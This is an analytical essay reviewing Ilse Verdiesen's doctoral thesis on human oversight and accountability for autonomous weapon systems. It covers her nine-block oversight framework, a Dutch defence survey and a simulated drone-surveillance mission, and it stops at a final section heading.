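# Ilse Verdiesen's doctoral thesis on human oversight of autonomous weapons

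## The accountability problem, the plan of the thesis and the first survey (2017–2019)

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* is the doctoral thesis of Ilse Verdiesen, a lieutenant colonel in the Dutch army, who defended it at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) on 3 April 2024. It is about weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and about who must answer for what they do. Her supervisors were Virginia Dignum, who works on responsible artificial intelligence at TU Delft and at Umeå University in Sweden, and Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at TU Delft.

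Governments discuss these weapons in an expert group under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One of the group's guiding principles, from 2018, is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, objects to letting machines make life-and-death decisions at all. Legal scholars and philosophers worry about an "accountability gap", where no human answers for the harm a weapon has done.

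Verdiesen did the research over six years alongside her army posts, with the army's support, and attended the UN expert group as a member of the Dutch delegation. She writes that the army allowed her to work independently. The Ministry of Defence welcomed the result, according to TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024), a news item from the day after her thesis defence. Her position gave her access to respondents whom few outside researchers could reach, but it also meant that the institution she was studying helped make the research possible.

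Engineers and soldiers usually use "control" to mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Verdiesen argues that nobody can intervene in this way once an autonomous weapon is in the air, so requiring human control is not enough to secure accountability. She instead studies human oversight, in which people and institutions supervise and review a weapon's use. She considers only technology that armed forces could field within about fifteen years, and takes the existing law of armed conflict as given.

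### A weapon that nobody can call back

Verdiesen adopts the definition in AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). The AIV and the CAVV are Dutch advisory bodies on international affairs and on public international law, and the ministers of foreign affairs and defence requested the report in April 2015. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped" by people. Verdiesen prefers this definition to others because it includes the preset criteria and ties the weapon to the military targeting process, in which a human decision comes before any deployment. Some prefer to have no definition, and a NATO policy paper of 2014 advised against one on the ground that machines are autonomous only in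 particular functions such as navigation.

Much of the argument depends on the last clause of the definition, which stipulates that nobody can recall an autonomous weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys an abort signal falls outside the definition, and an operator keeps control of it in the ordinary sense until it strikes. So the case against relying on control holds for the weapons the definition covers, but how many real weapons it covers is a separate question.

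Verdiesen holds that even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, because people set its goals and decide on its deployment. She takes the term from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who treat autonomy as a relation in which x is autonomous about μ with respect to y. In the thesis's example, an operator (y) gives a drone (x) a destination as GPS coordinates, and the drone works out its own route (μ). The thesis labels the route "the goal μ", which is slightly confusing because the goal is the destination. The drone would have goal autonomy if it set its own goals, and social autonomy if it could carry them out without other agents.

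This undercuts some of the talk about machines that decide to go to war, and it helps with accountability because there is always a human decision to ask about. But Verdiesen also concludes that ongoing human control is impossible in a case of executive autonomy, which does not follow. The drone in her own example chooses its own route, yet an operator can still order it home. Again, the clause about attacks that nobody can stop is what rules out ongoing control.

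### Responsibility, accountability and three gaps

In everyday speech, "responsibility" covers both having a duty to take care and being open to blame. Verdiesen separates the two, drawing on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. In the forward-looking sense, A is responsible to B for X if A owes it to B to see to it that X. In the backward-looking sense, A is responsible to B for X if it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X. A commander who has to keep a strike away from a village has forward-looking responsibility. If a missile hits the village and the commander has to explain why, that responsibility is backward-looking.

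Accountability, like blameworthiness and liability, is a backward-looking form of responsibility, but it requires less than blameworthiness does. According to Van de Poel, a blameworthy person must have been able to act responsibly, be causally connected to the outcome through an act or omission, and be under reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing. An accountable person only has to explain what he or she did, and the explanation may well show that it was right.

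Verdiesen follows Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in treating accountability as a mechanism. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, audit offices and professional bodies are all forums. The general public is at best a weak one, because it lacks formal powers to judge and punish. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control in general. For example, a direct order controls a soldier's behaviour without anyone explaining their conduct to a forum.

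Using these distinctions, Verdiesen finds that much of the literature on accountability gaps is about something else. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, fears serious violations of humanitarian law for which no person is criminally liable, which is a gap in liability. The correction is fair, but it does not solve Crootof's problem. Suppose that an officer gives a court a full account of a strike, and the court finds that neither the officer nor anyone else did wrong, although the weapon hit people it should not have hit. Accountability in Verdiesen's sense has then worked as it should, but there is still no one who is criminally liable for the strike.

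Verdiesen then describes three gaps of her own, one for each layer of a model that J. van den Berg drew up for cyberspace.

- The technical gap arises when designers build a system whose decisions nobody can retrieve. The operators then cannot give a meaningful account of what happened through the machine.
- In the socio-technical gap the information exists and an expert could read it, but the operators lack the skill or knowledge to do so. They may also lack the motive, if nobody ever asks them.
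- The governance gap is the absence of an institution that presses operators, commanders and engineers to explain themselves, even where they could. The same absence leaves people at the lower levels unprotected when the real decision, or the failure to decide, lay higher up.

Closing one gap leaves the others open. A complete flight log is of little use to an operator who cannot interpret it, and even a well-trained operator with a complete log gives no account if no forum wants one.

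In her master's thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017), Verdiesen drew a hierarchy that leads from the value of accountability, through two norms, to design requirements. The norms are transparent decision-making and insight into the algorithm. The weapon should display its decision tree, its sensor images and the variables it weighed, such as expected collateral damage. It should also let an independent party, such as a war tribunal, download the changes that the algorithm had made through learning. All of these requirements bear on the technical gap and some also bear on the socio-technical one, but design alone cannot create a tribunal to examine the information. In the doctoral thesis she keeps the hierarchy only as a general guide, partly because every step from a value to a measurable requirement needs a further value judgement.

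### Meaningful human control

The usual answer to worries about accountability is meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, but for years it had no agreed meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis in theories of free will and moral responsibility. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least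 one human in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires that someone be able to stop the weapon in flight, so Verdiesen's point about launched weapons is a much weaker objection to her supervisor's theory than to the narrower idea of one operator steering one machine. She acknowledges this in her literature review. She finds that the theory lacks an institutional side, the bodies that check and discuss a system's behaviour, and she offers oversight as a complement to meaningful human control.

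### How the thesis is built

The thesis has five parts, and the middle three follow Value-Sensitive Design, a method for taking human values into account while designing a technology. A conceptual investigation identifies the people the technology affects and the values at stake. An empirical investigation studies how those people understand and experience the values, and a technical one examines the features of the technology. The method is iterative, so a finding in one investigation can lead the researcher to revisit another.

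Part I is the introduction. Part II, the conceptual phase, contains the literature review (chapter 2) and the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid of nine blocks (chapter 3). Part III reports interviews and a deliberation among experts (chapter 4). Part IV presents a computer model of drone missions (chapter 5). Part V contains the conclusions and the discussion (chapters 6 and 7).

Much of this had appeared before. According to the notes in the thesis, chapter 2 reuses parts of the master's thesis and of Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum's *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). Chapter 3 draws on the same 2019 paper and on a 2021 article about military surveillance drones by Verdiesen, Andrea Aler Tubella and Dignum, which is also the source of chapter 5. Chapter 4 comes from a 2022 article with Dignum. The notes are not quite reliable. The 2019 paper reports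 a survey and contains no framework. Another 2021 journal article does present the framework, but the thesis includes it only in the list of publications, not in the chapter notes or the bibliography.

Verdiesen acknowledges two departures from Value-Sensitive Design. She models the planning and evaluation of missions rather than designing a weapon, which would have been far too large a project. She also skips the full stakeholder analysis and works with four "obvious" groups: the military, policymakers, industry and non-governmental organisations. The second departure matters more, because the method is also meant to consider indirect stakeholders, people who are affected by a technology but don't use it. For an armed drone, these are mainly the civilians below it. Her list includes them only through organisations that may speak for them.

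### The survey at the Dutch Ministry of Defence

For the values at stake, Verdiesen relied on her master's thesis, which she prepared during a five-month army posting to the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and defended in August 2017. There she mainly studied whether military personnel see an autonomous weapon as a mere tool or as something with a mind of its own, and her work on moral values was secondary and exploratory. The 2019 paper covers only the values and adds a second sample.

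The first sample came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Verdiesen and colleagues e-mailed an anonymous link to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on. They received 327 responses, of which 239 were usable. Of these, 149 came from military personnel and 90 from civilian employees of the ministry. All but 12 of the 239 respondents were men. The second sample was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

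Respondents read a short story about a supply convoy heading to a camp near Mosul in Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed, with four people and large weapon-shaped objects inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing all four people in the car and five children who were playing near the road. The story had three versions, which differed only in the weapon. In the first, the drone was "Human Operated". In the second, it was autonomous, with no further information. The third added that the autonomous drone "independently deliberates between a series of options" and weighs the pros and cons before it attacks.

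Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), one for each of nine "values": blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. The statement for trust was that the drone "can be trusted to take the correct actions in the future". For human dignity it was that the drone's actions respect human dignity, and for anxiety that they "worry me". The ministry sample gave these mean scores:

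| Statement about | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone, no further information | Autonomous drone that "deliberates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| Anxiety | 53 | 67 | 72 |
| Human dignity | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| Blame | 23 | 15 | 18 |

In her master's thesis, Verdiesen reports differences between the human-operated and the autonomous drone that are statistically significant at the 5% level on trust, confidence, dignity, anxiety and support, but not on fairness or expectations. The trust and confidence statements are nearly identical, so they hardly count as two findings. Telling people that the drone deliberated made no significant difference to trust, dignity or anxiety. The word "autonomous" was apparently enough to produce the differences. This fits her main finding that the ministry's staff ascribed more agency to the autonomous drone than to the human-operated one, even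 when the story gave them no reason to. She therefore rejected her hypothesis that they would see it only as a tool.

All these scores are reactions to a strike that killed five children. Verdiesen chose a bad outcome because her pilot studies had shown the clearest effects there. The deaths help explain why even the human-operated drone scores below 50 on trust and dignity. The survey doesn't show whether the difference would be as large after a strike that went well.

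The civilians on Mechanical Turk answered differently. They too were more anxious about the autonomous drone (66 and 70 for its two versions, against 58 for the human-operated one), but their trust hardly varied, between 40 and 43, and their ratings for human dignity were nearly the same (29 for the human-operated drone and 31 for both autonomous versions). According to the abstract of the 2019 paper, however, both groups perceive autonomous weapons as having less respect for human dignity, and the authors present dignity and anxiety as common ground for the debate. In their data, the two groups share greater anxiety about autonomous weapons, which the authors concede is an emotion and not a moral value, and lower support for them.

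The versions of the ministry survey differed only in a few words, so differences in the answers can be attributed to those words if respondents were assigned to versions at random. There is some doubt about that, because the human-operated version ended up with 64 respondents and the plain autonomous version with 96. Verdiesen suggests that people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons may have dropped out when they met an ordinary drone. Her other explanation is a software fault, which would do less harm to the comparison. No one can generalise from the averages to the whole ministry, let alone to other armed forces, because colleagues passed the link to one another and nobody knows who declined to answer.

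Even so, the result shows that at least some people in an organisation that might use these weapons share campaigners' unease about them. Verdiesen cautions that this does not mean they disapprove of the weapons. She is less careful when she sets the dignity scores against the philosopher Asa Kasher, who argues that respect for dignity depends on the intentions of the person who uses a weapon and not on the nature of the device. Her respondents evidently felt otherwise, but a survey of perceptions cannot refute a claim about what respect for dignity ought to depend on.

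The most awkward limit for the later thesis is that accountability was not among the nine values. The nearest measure is blame. The ministry's staff blamed the human-operated drone more, while the civilians blamed the autonomous one more (49 and 50, against 29). The statement was "The drone is to blame for the action", which is odd to ask about a human-operated drone, and some respondents may have been blaming the operator. The pilot studies also asked about the commander. In the first pilot, respondents shifted harm from the drone to the commander when the story gave the weapon little agency, but this effect did not return in the second. Verdiesen wrote that she was "not quite sure what is going on" and left the chain of responsibility out of the final study.

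## The oversight framework and the gaps it finds (2020–2021)

Verdiesen addresses the accountability problem with a grid of nine blocks for checking who or what controls a weapon before, during and after its use. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum named it the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). The journal *Minds and Machines* published the article online in August 2020 and in its 2021 volume. Chapter 3 of the thesis repeats much of the article word for word.

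In *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 outline of her doctoral project, Verdiesen had argued that the autonomy, interactivity and adaptability of these weapons rule out control in the strict sense, so another approach is necessary. The framework is her attempt to spell out that approach.

### Three ideas of control

The grid has three layers because Verdiesen and colleagues found three ideas of control in the literature and thought each too narrow on its own. Engineers use "control" to mean a feedback loop, which compares a system's output with its goal and acts to reduce the difference. Household thermostats and nuclear power plants both use one. But the loop does not include a person who must later answer for what the machine did.

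Control in the socio-technical sense is the power of one agent to influence another's behaviour, for example through laws, sanctions or political instructions. This definition includes people but does not explicitly cover power over intelligent machines. Control in the governance sense means that institutions supervise others. Here the article relies on Udo Pesch, who argues that engineers have no clear forum to answer to. They deal with the market, the state and science at once, and use codes of conduct and methods such as Value-Sensitive Design as substitutes for one.

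The three phases come from work on delegation. Madalina Busuioc, who studied European Union agencies, distinguishes control in advance, ongoing control and control after the fact. Control in advance sets the limits of an agent's freedom. She describes ongoing control as direct but informal, because it specifies the agent's goals and leaves the actions open. Control after the fact is accountability.

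### The nine blocks

Each cell of the grid below lists the framework's component first, then the instrument the Dutch armed forces use for it.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Supervision in advance: mission mandate | 2. No component found in the literature: targeting process | 3. Review: post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | 4. Control in advance: rules of engagement | 5. Ongoing control: forward air control | 6. Accountability: After Action Report |
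| Technical | 7. Input: weapon control status | 8. Feedback mechanism: guided missiles (or fire-and-forget) | 9. Output: battle damage assessment |

The technical layer concerns the weapon itself, which must be able to receive the right input from its operator (block 7), such as the boundaries of its permitted area. While the weapon is in use, a feedback mechanism must check its behaviour against its goals (block 8). Afterwards, people must be able to verify the output and understand the processes that led to it (block 9), for instance by checking whether the weapon stayed inside the boundaries.

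The socio-technical layer covers the operators, including their psychology and motivation. Before deployment, they must set suitable control measures and have a realistic idea of what the weapon can and cannot do (block 4). During deployment, they must understand what the weapon is doing well enough to supervise it (block 5). Afterwards, they must be able to assess and account for its behaviour (block 6).

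The governance layer requires forums before deployment, and everyone must know who answers to whom (block 1). After deployment, the forums need the power to demand an account and to impose sanctions if it is unsatisfactory (block 3). Verdiesen and her co-authors found no process in the academic literature for oversight during deployment, so they left block 2 empty.

A fault in one block can affect the others. Suppose an operator enters the wrong boundary for the area of operation. The weapon compares its position with that boundary, detects no deviation and flies over a district that the rules of engagement had excluded. Its log shows full compliance. The operator reports in good faith that the weapon operated as instructed, and reviewers who rely on the report find nothing wrong. The mistake is discovered only if somebody compares the input with the rules. Faults at the top spread more widely.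 According to Verdiesen and colleagues, poor supervision before deployment can affect every other block, down to the weapon's output.

They trace another effect of the empty block. If no independent institution watches during deployment, nobody can confirm that an operator's report is accurate. The report is then less reliable, and so is any later review that depends on it. This part of the argument is convincing. They also suggest that the missing institution may weaken the operators' ongoing control, but they do not explain how, and a soldier can guide a missile without an outside observer.

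### The Dutch instruments

Before a mission, the United Nations or NATO issues a mandate, which results from political deliberation and describes the mission's tasks but gives no specifics on weapons. The rules of engagement follow from the mandate and set out when and how troops may use force. Commanders also settle who commands whom and which area each unit is responsible for. The rules of engagement limit the options for the weapon control status, a setting chosen after deliberation that fixes the level of control over a weapon.

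During a mission, a forward air controller, who directs air strikes, can apply different levels of control to the release of a weapon. After release, some guided missiles have a feedback loop, but most weapons are "fire-and-forget" and have none.

After a strike, the armed forces assess the damage, including collateral damage. That assessment feeds into the After Action Report, which goes through the military police to the Public Prosecution Service. In the Netherlands this happens after every use of a weapon. When the mission is over, the government evaluates it for parliament and publishes a report online that mentions the rules of engagement and the number of times troops used weapons. Another evaluation follows five years later only if the government asks for one. Because these reviews are done nationally, their lessons seldom reach the next mandate, which is international.

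Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that existing instruments cover all the blocks, at least for conventional weapons. This is generous, because an instrument can count as covering a block while doing very little. A mandate with nothing specific about weapons provides little oversight of which weapon is chosen, and parliament cannot judge an individual strike from a total. The After Action Report is stronger because it regularly reaches a prosecutor outside the operational chain of command, although the prosecutor starts from the military's own account.

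### Why the targeting process does not close the gap

The literature left block 2 empty, but the authors found a candidate in military practice. Targeting is the cycle through which a headquarters turns strategic aims into strikes. It has six phases:

1. the commander's intent, objectives and guidance
2. target development
3. analysis of the available capabilities
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
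5. mission planning and execution
6. assessment

The cycle belongs in the governance layer during deployment because it runs while an operation is under way and connects high-level decisions with individual attacks.

It does not provide the oversight the authors have in mind, because the military runs it and no independent institution monitors it. They compare soldiers with Pesch's engineers because nobody from outside calls on them to reflect on their values while they work. Soldiers who break the law must answer to a military court, but only afterwards.

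The framework also divides time into the periods before, during and after the deployment of a *weapon*, while the targeting cycle belongs to a campaign that may last for months. The article does not discuss this difficulty. When a drone is already in the air, nearly all of the targeting cycle is over, and the assessment is still to come. The 2020 article lists the targeting process twice, in block 2 and among the control measures before deployment. In her thesis, Verdiesen drops the pre-deployment entry without giving a reason. This makes the grid tidier but hides the fact that most of the cycle takes place before launch, which leaves block 2 almost as empty in practice as it was in the literature.

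### What autonomy changes

With an autonomous weapon, the blocks before deployment can stay much as they are, because a person still enters the target criteria under the rules of engagement and the mandate. The blocks after deployment also keep their instruments. The technical block during deployment contains the weapon's own feedback loop, similar to the one in a heat-seeking missile. Verdiesen and colleagues accept that current instruments are sufficient to limit where, for how long and with what weapons a force operates.

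They find gaps in the other two blocks of the middle column. In block 5, the operator has no way to control the specific actions the weapon takes to reach its goal. This is a socio-technical accountability gap. In block 2, no independent institution monitors those actions, which is a governance gap.

They are more careful about weapons with only partial autonomy. Designers may let operators intervene, but whether operators could do so effectively is an open question, given the speed and complexity of such systems. The answer depends partly on whether the blocks before and after deployment give operators the skill and motivation to do their job. It also depends on how well institutions control the choice of weapons and the division of tasks. This passage gets less attention than the two gaps, but it applies to many more weapons than the strict definition covers.

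### Is the missing control a discovery?

Block 5 of the grid is empty because the definition that Verdiesen adopts already rules out stopping an attack, so the gap does not come from applying the grid.

Verdiesen and colleagues give a different reason, the weapon's executive autonomy. But ongoing control, as Busuioc defines it, leaves the choice of means to the agent, so a weapon with executive autonomy could still be under ongoing control. This mismatch is easier to see in the thesis than in the article, because in the thesis Verdiesen quotes Busuioc's definition right next to her own description of block 5.

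Other definitions leave open whether an operator can stop the weapon. The law lecturer Elliot Winter, in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), quotes the US Department of Defense's definition, which covers weapons that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A drone with a working abort button can meet that definition. Winter also quotes an April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group, which calls on states to ensure that such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner". If states adopt that standard, the weapons that fail it will be the ones that meet Verdiesen's definition. The practical job in block 5 would then be to make sure operators can use the off switch in time, which is better than declaring the block empty.

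The inability to stop an attack is not unique to autonomous weapons either. Verdiesen and her co-authors acknowledge that most weapons in use are fire-and-forget, so a forward air controller's influence usually ends when the weapon is released. The important difference is what people know at release. Someone who fires an ordinary missile has normally already chosen the target, whereas someone who uses an autonomous weapon has chosen a description of targets, and the weapon later detects who or what matches it. An argument for new oversight would be stronger if it started from this difference rather than from the inability to intervene.

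In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology argues that operational limits and targeting parameters set in advance can keep a weapon under meaningful human control even when nobody can influence it in flight. He gives the example of a smart thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. A colleague with a medical condition comes to visit, and the room is too cold for him. Wood maintains that the thermostat was under control all along and that the owner simply forgot about the colleague. In the same way, he argues, a weapon can extend the will of the person who deploys it, and that person remains responsible for the result.

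Wood does not discuss Verdiesen's framework, but if he is right, the blocks before deployment can make up for much of what is missing in block 5. His argument weakens the case for independent oversight less. He assumes throughout that those who develop and deploy the weapons act in good faith, but oversight exists partly for cases where they do not. He is also concerned with who is responsible for an attack, while a forum must also find out what happened during it.

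### What an independent monitor could do

A different objection applies to the gap in block 2, which autonomy did not create. No independent institution monitors an artillery barrage in progress either. Verdiesen and colleagues count the military's own targeting process as an oversight mechanism when they place the Dutch instruments in the grid, but they find a gap for autonomous weapons because there they require an independent mechanism. One could defend the stricter requirement by arguing that an autonomous strike leaves fewer witnesses, since no soldier need have identified the target and decided to fire at it. But then they should state that the framework applies a higher standard to these weapons.

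A monitor would also make no difference to the people on the ground if nobody can stop the attack. An institution that sees the attack going wrong can then only record the fact. Verdiesen and her co-authors hope that their combination of mechanisms "may ensure solid controllability and accountability", but a monitor in block 2 does not make the attack it observes any more controllable.

An independent record can add a good deal to accountability, and this is the best reply to the objection. A forum has to question an actor and judge the answers, which is hard if all its information comes from that actor. It is harder still if the operator did not see the strike and can only repeat what the machine recorded. With an independent record, a court or an auditor could check whether the weapon kept to its criteria and whether those criteria were sensible. The armed forces could delay the next launch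 while someone investigates the last one. The authors also point out that accountability works in advance, because people who expect to explain themselves tend to act more carefully. The record could therefore affect the decision to launch, although it comes too late to change the attack itself.

This reply makes a strong case for independent evidence and a weaker one for an institution that watches in real time. If a drone returns to base, an outside body could read a sealed recorder afterwards, much as accident investigators do with aircraft. Block 2 would then need only a better technical record and a review body with the right to see it, not a separate monitor. Live monitoring is most useful when the weapon destroys itself on impact and has to transmit its data first. But a weapon that can send data to a monitor could often also receive an order to abort, so its designers would have to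 explain why nobody can stop it. There may be good reasons, such as enemy jamming or an attack that is over in seconds, but they will differ from weapon to weapon.

### Three options, and the version in the thesis

The article ends with three options for future work, one in each layer of the middle column:

- In the governance layer, a monitoring process could fill block 2. The authors suggest looking for models in the literature on policy and organisations.
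- In the socio-technical layer, a new mechanism could fill block 5. They propose to examine whether a broad notion of meaningful human control would do, one in which a weapon responds to the reasons of several people or even of a company or a state.
- In the technical layer, a mechanism in block 8 could control the goal of the system. Policymakers and engineers often propose this as a way to make up for the missing control in block 5.

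They intended to study all three, and expected changes during deployment to require further changes before and after it. They also suggested trying the framework on self-driving cars and on drones for firefighting or disaster relief.

Some of the options are more promising than others. If a mechanism in block 5 allowed people to intervene, the weapon would no longer fit the definition. If it only made the weapon responsive to human reasons, designers and commanders would do most of the work before launch, and it would be odd to call that ongoing control. The technical option is compatible with the definition because a weapon can enforce a boundary on itself with nobody watching. The monitor is too, provided that its purpose is accountability.

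In the thesis, Verdiesen mainly develops the monitor. She replaces the list of options with the Glass Box framework, a method for checking a system's observable behaviour against requirements that people derive from values. She places monitoring in block 2 and verification in the technical layer beneath it, and treats block 5 as a black box. She writes that this could mitigate both gaps. However, it gives the operator no more control during the attack.

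Her other changes are small and mostly make the text more cautious. Where the article states that oversight during deployment "is lacking", the thesis has "seems to be lacking". In a new passage on validation, she explains that she improved the framework with feedback from academic, military and industry experts in presentations, group discussions and interviews, and that a structured study should still test whether it holds. The grid is a well-informed way of sorting control mechanisms, but she is right that it still needs testing. Neither the article nor the chapter tests whether forces that fill more of its blocks are better at holding people to account.

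A year after Verdiesen's thesis, an outside evaluation applied the framework to the Dutch army. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, used three policy documents and eleven interviews with people in operational, legal and technical roles. Schipper found the framework useful for diagnosing and mapping gaps in oversight, but concluded that it "falls short in prescribing solutions".

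The interviews and documents also pointed to two weaknesses outside the blocks that Verdiesen marks as gaps. One was in the review after use, where Schipper expects autonomous weapons to erode accountability. The other was the difficulty of carrying out thorough Article 36 reviews, the legal reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states. These reviews take place before deployment, but the grid of Dutch instruments omits them. Another weakness is in block 2, in the targeting cycle, where the army would delegate authority to weapons that cannot reliably comply with humanitarian law.

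## A simulated drone mission and an expert deliberation (2021–2023)

Verdiesen turned to the Glass Box framework to mitigate the two gaps in the middle column of her grid. Andrea Aler Tubella, a computer scientist at Umeå University, and colleagues had proposed the framework in 2019. Its users check a system's observable inputs and outputs against their values without looking inside the system. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (2021), Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum adapted the method to drones and built a small simulation of a surveillance mission. In November 2021, two months after that article came out, Verdiesen asked a panel of experts which values matter when an armed drone protects soldiers.

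### From values to checks

The framework begins with an interpretation stage. The people involved in a deployment turn a value into norms, which require or forbid something, and then turn the norms into testable requirements. For example, lawfulness is a basic value for any drone flight. One norm under it is to respect the flight rules, and the requirements for that norm include a maximum height and a ban on flying near airports. Meeting a requirement "counts as" meeting the norm only in a particular context, since a height that is fine over open country may be illegal over a city.

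Verdiesen and colleagues want operators to take part in this stage, ideally with legal advice. Every new context needs new norms, so they argue that the stage makes an organisation think about the risks of each deployment. That is optimistic, because a busy headquarters can instead copy its norms from the previous mission.

In the observation stage, reviewers test whether the system and its operators met the requirements. Some tests can be automatic, such as a flag when a drone leaves its planned path, and others need a person. Thorough checks can delay operations, so the authors allow reviewers to do some of them at random intervals. The results then carry back up the hierarchy, so a norm holds if its requirements do, and a value holds if its norms do. A failed test should lead to a review of the flight and an accountability process.

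The weakest part of the method is inferring from the requirements whether the value was upheld. A drone that stayed low enough and away from airports has met two requirements, but whether its flight was lawful also depends on everything the list left out.

The main adaptation for drones is to apply norms to the operators as well as to the machine. These norms require safety checks before take-off, authorisations and human review of the collected data. Reviewers can check whether these requirements were met even when they know little about the drone.

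### Why the machine stays closed

The framework treats the drone as a black box, meaning that nobody examines its internal logic. Verdiesen and colleagues chose this approach because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the people who have to act on the checks may lack the training to understand it. The method also doesn't depend on any particular AI technique, so it doesn't need to change when the technology does.

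The second reason is better, because a ministry that buys weapons can require access to the software in the contract, but it can't turn every commander or member of parliament into a programmer. In her master's thesis, Verdiesen had still wanted insight into the algorithm itself. Reviewers who use only the Glass Box framework can establish that a drone entered a forbidden zone, but often not why, so the technical accountability gap remains.

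### The simulated mission

The drone in the simulation is unarmed and gathers intelligence over an area where soldiers may later operate. Verdiesen and colleagues say they do not mean to endorse military surveillance drones, and Verdiesen adds in the thesis that not all the researchers were comfortable working on a weapon scenario. Because the simulation has no targets, it leaves out the hardest norms, those about whom a weapon may attack.

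They modelled the mission as a Coloured Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram of a process in which places stand for states (such as "map available") and transitions stand for events (such as "calculate the flight path"). Places can hold tokens, and an event can happen only when every place that leads into it holds one. The event then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. This makes it easy to model steps that run side by side or a step that must wait for two others. In a *coloured* net the tokens also carry data, so a single diagram can track different missions or drones.

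Verdiesen based the steps on a US handbook on unmanned aircraft and conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. She also interviewed two operators from the air force's drone squadron and a researcher who had worked in the air force.

The drone has to obey three norms: stay within the area of operation, keep out of a restricted operating zone, and avoid an electronic warfare threat, a place where an enemy could disrupt its systems. All three come from existing military practice, so the simulation starts halfway down the hierarchy, with norms that nobody derived from a value. The planning process runs as follows:

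1. The planners check that they have a map and that the weather is good enough for the camera. If there is no map they request one, and if the weather is bad they replan the mission.
2. They check the criteria for the three areas. If they don't know the boundaries of the area of operation, for example, they request them and check again.
3. They calculate the flight path.
4. They ask for approval. If the answer is no, they must first solve the problem behind the refusal.
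5. They request a drone and fly the mission, after which the drone returns to the pool.

After the flight, an evaluator checks in parallel whether the drone obeyed the three norms and whether it kept to its planned path. Both results go into a debrief report, and any violations become lessons for the next mission.

The two checks are more useful together than the authors point out. If the drone followed its path and still crossed the restricted zone, the plan was wrong, and the planner should explain why. If it left the path and crossed the zone, the machine probably failed or somebody interfered with it. If it left the path without breaking a norm, it may have made a sensible detour. A reviewer can therefore often tell where to start asking questions, even without seeing how the drone works internally.

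The checks depend on accurate data. A wrong boundary goes unnoticed if the evaluator uses it too. The flight record presumably comes from the drone's own navigation system, which electronic warfare can feed false signals. The evidence is therefore least reliable when the drone has broken the third norm.

Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that people can set criteria before a flight and evaluate them afterwards, which few would have doubted. They call the model a "toy example" but also write that it demonstrates that a monitoring process can "guarantee" human oversight. In chapter 5 of the thesis, Verdiesen replaces "guarantee" with "implement", but she still uses "guarantee" in her conclusions.

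Software can work through every state that a Petri net can reach, so Verdiesen could have used the model to prove, for instance, that no drone ever takes off without approval or that no recorded violation disappears before the debrief. She describes a tool for this but did not run the analysis, and notes that users would need experience with the programming language Java. She also proposes that an independent researcher ask drone experts whether the simulated steps match real ones, but she did not have time to validate the simulation in either way.

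### Nobody watches the flight

The model has no checks between take-off and landing. Verdiesen and colleagues assume that there is no contact with the drone in flight, because communications may fail, an enemy may disrupt them or the operator may be unprepared. The last reason is odd, since an unprepared operator is the kind of problem that oversight ought to prevent. The authors acknowledge that, on this assumption, nobody can notice a violation or intervene during the flight.

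In the thesis, Verdiesen nevertheless assigns parts of the simulation to the middle column of her grid. She places the coordinates of the three areas, which planners enter before take-off, in block 2, where she had found no independent monitor. She places the check of the flight path, which an evaluator carries out after landing, in block 8, the technical block of the same column. Neither step takes place during deployment, so block 2 still has no independent monitor. The Glass Box framework does allow automatic warnings during a flight, and the authors say they could add norms for in-flight behaviour where contact is possible.

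In the last column, Verdiesen names the drone as the actor, the flight path as the conduct and the mission debrief as the forum. The drone is a poor fit because an actor in Bovens's sense must explain and justify its conduct, and a drone can only supply data. Making it the actor also conflicts with the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines. The model already contains better candidates, such as the person who approved the mission or the planner who entered the coordinates.

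The debrief is also doubtful as a forum. It may be a good place to ask questions, but Verdiesen does not say who in it can pass judgement or impose consequences. The model does not include the public prosecutor, who receives the After Action Reports.

### The road-clearing scenario

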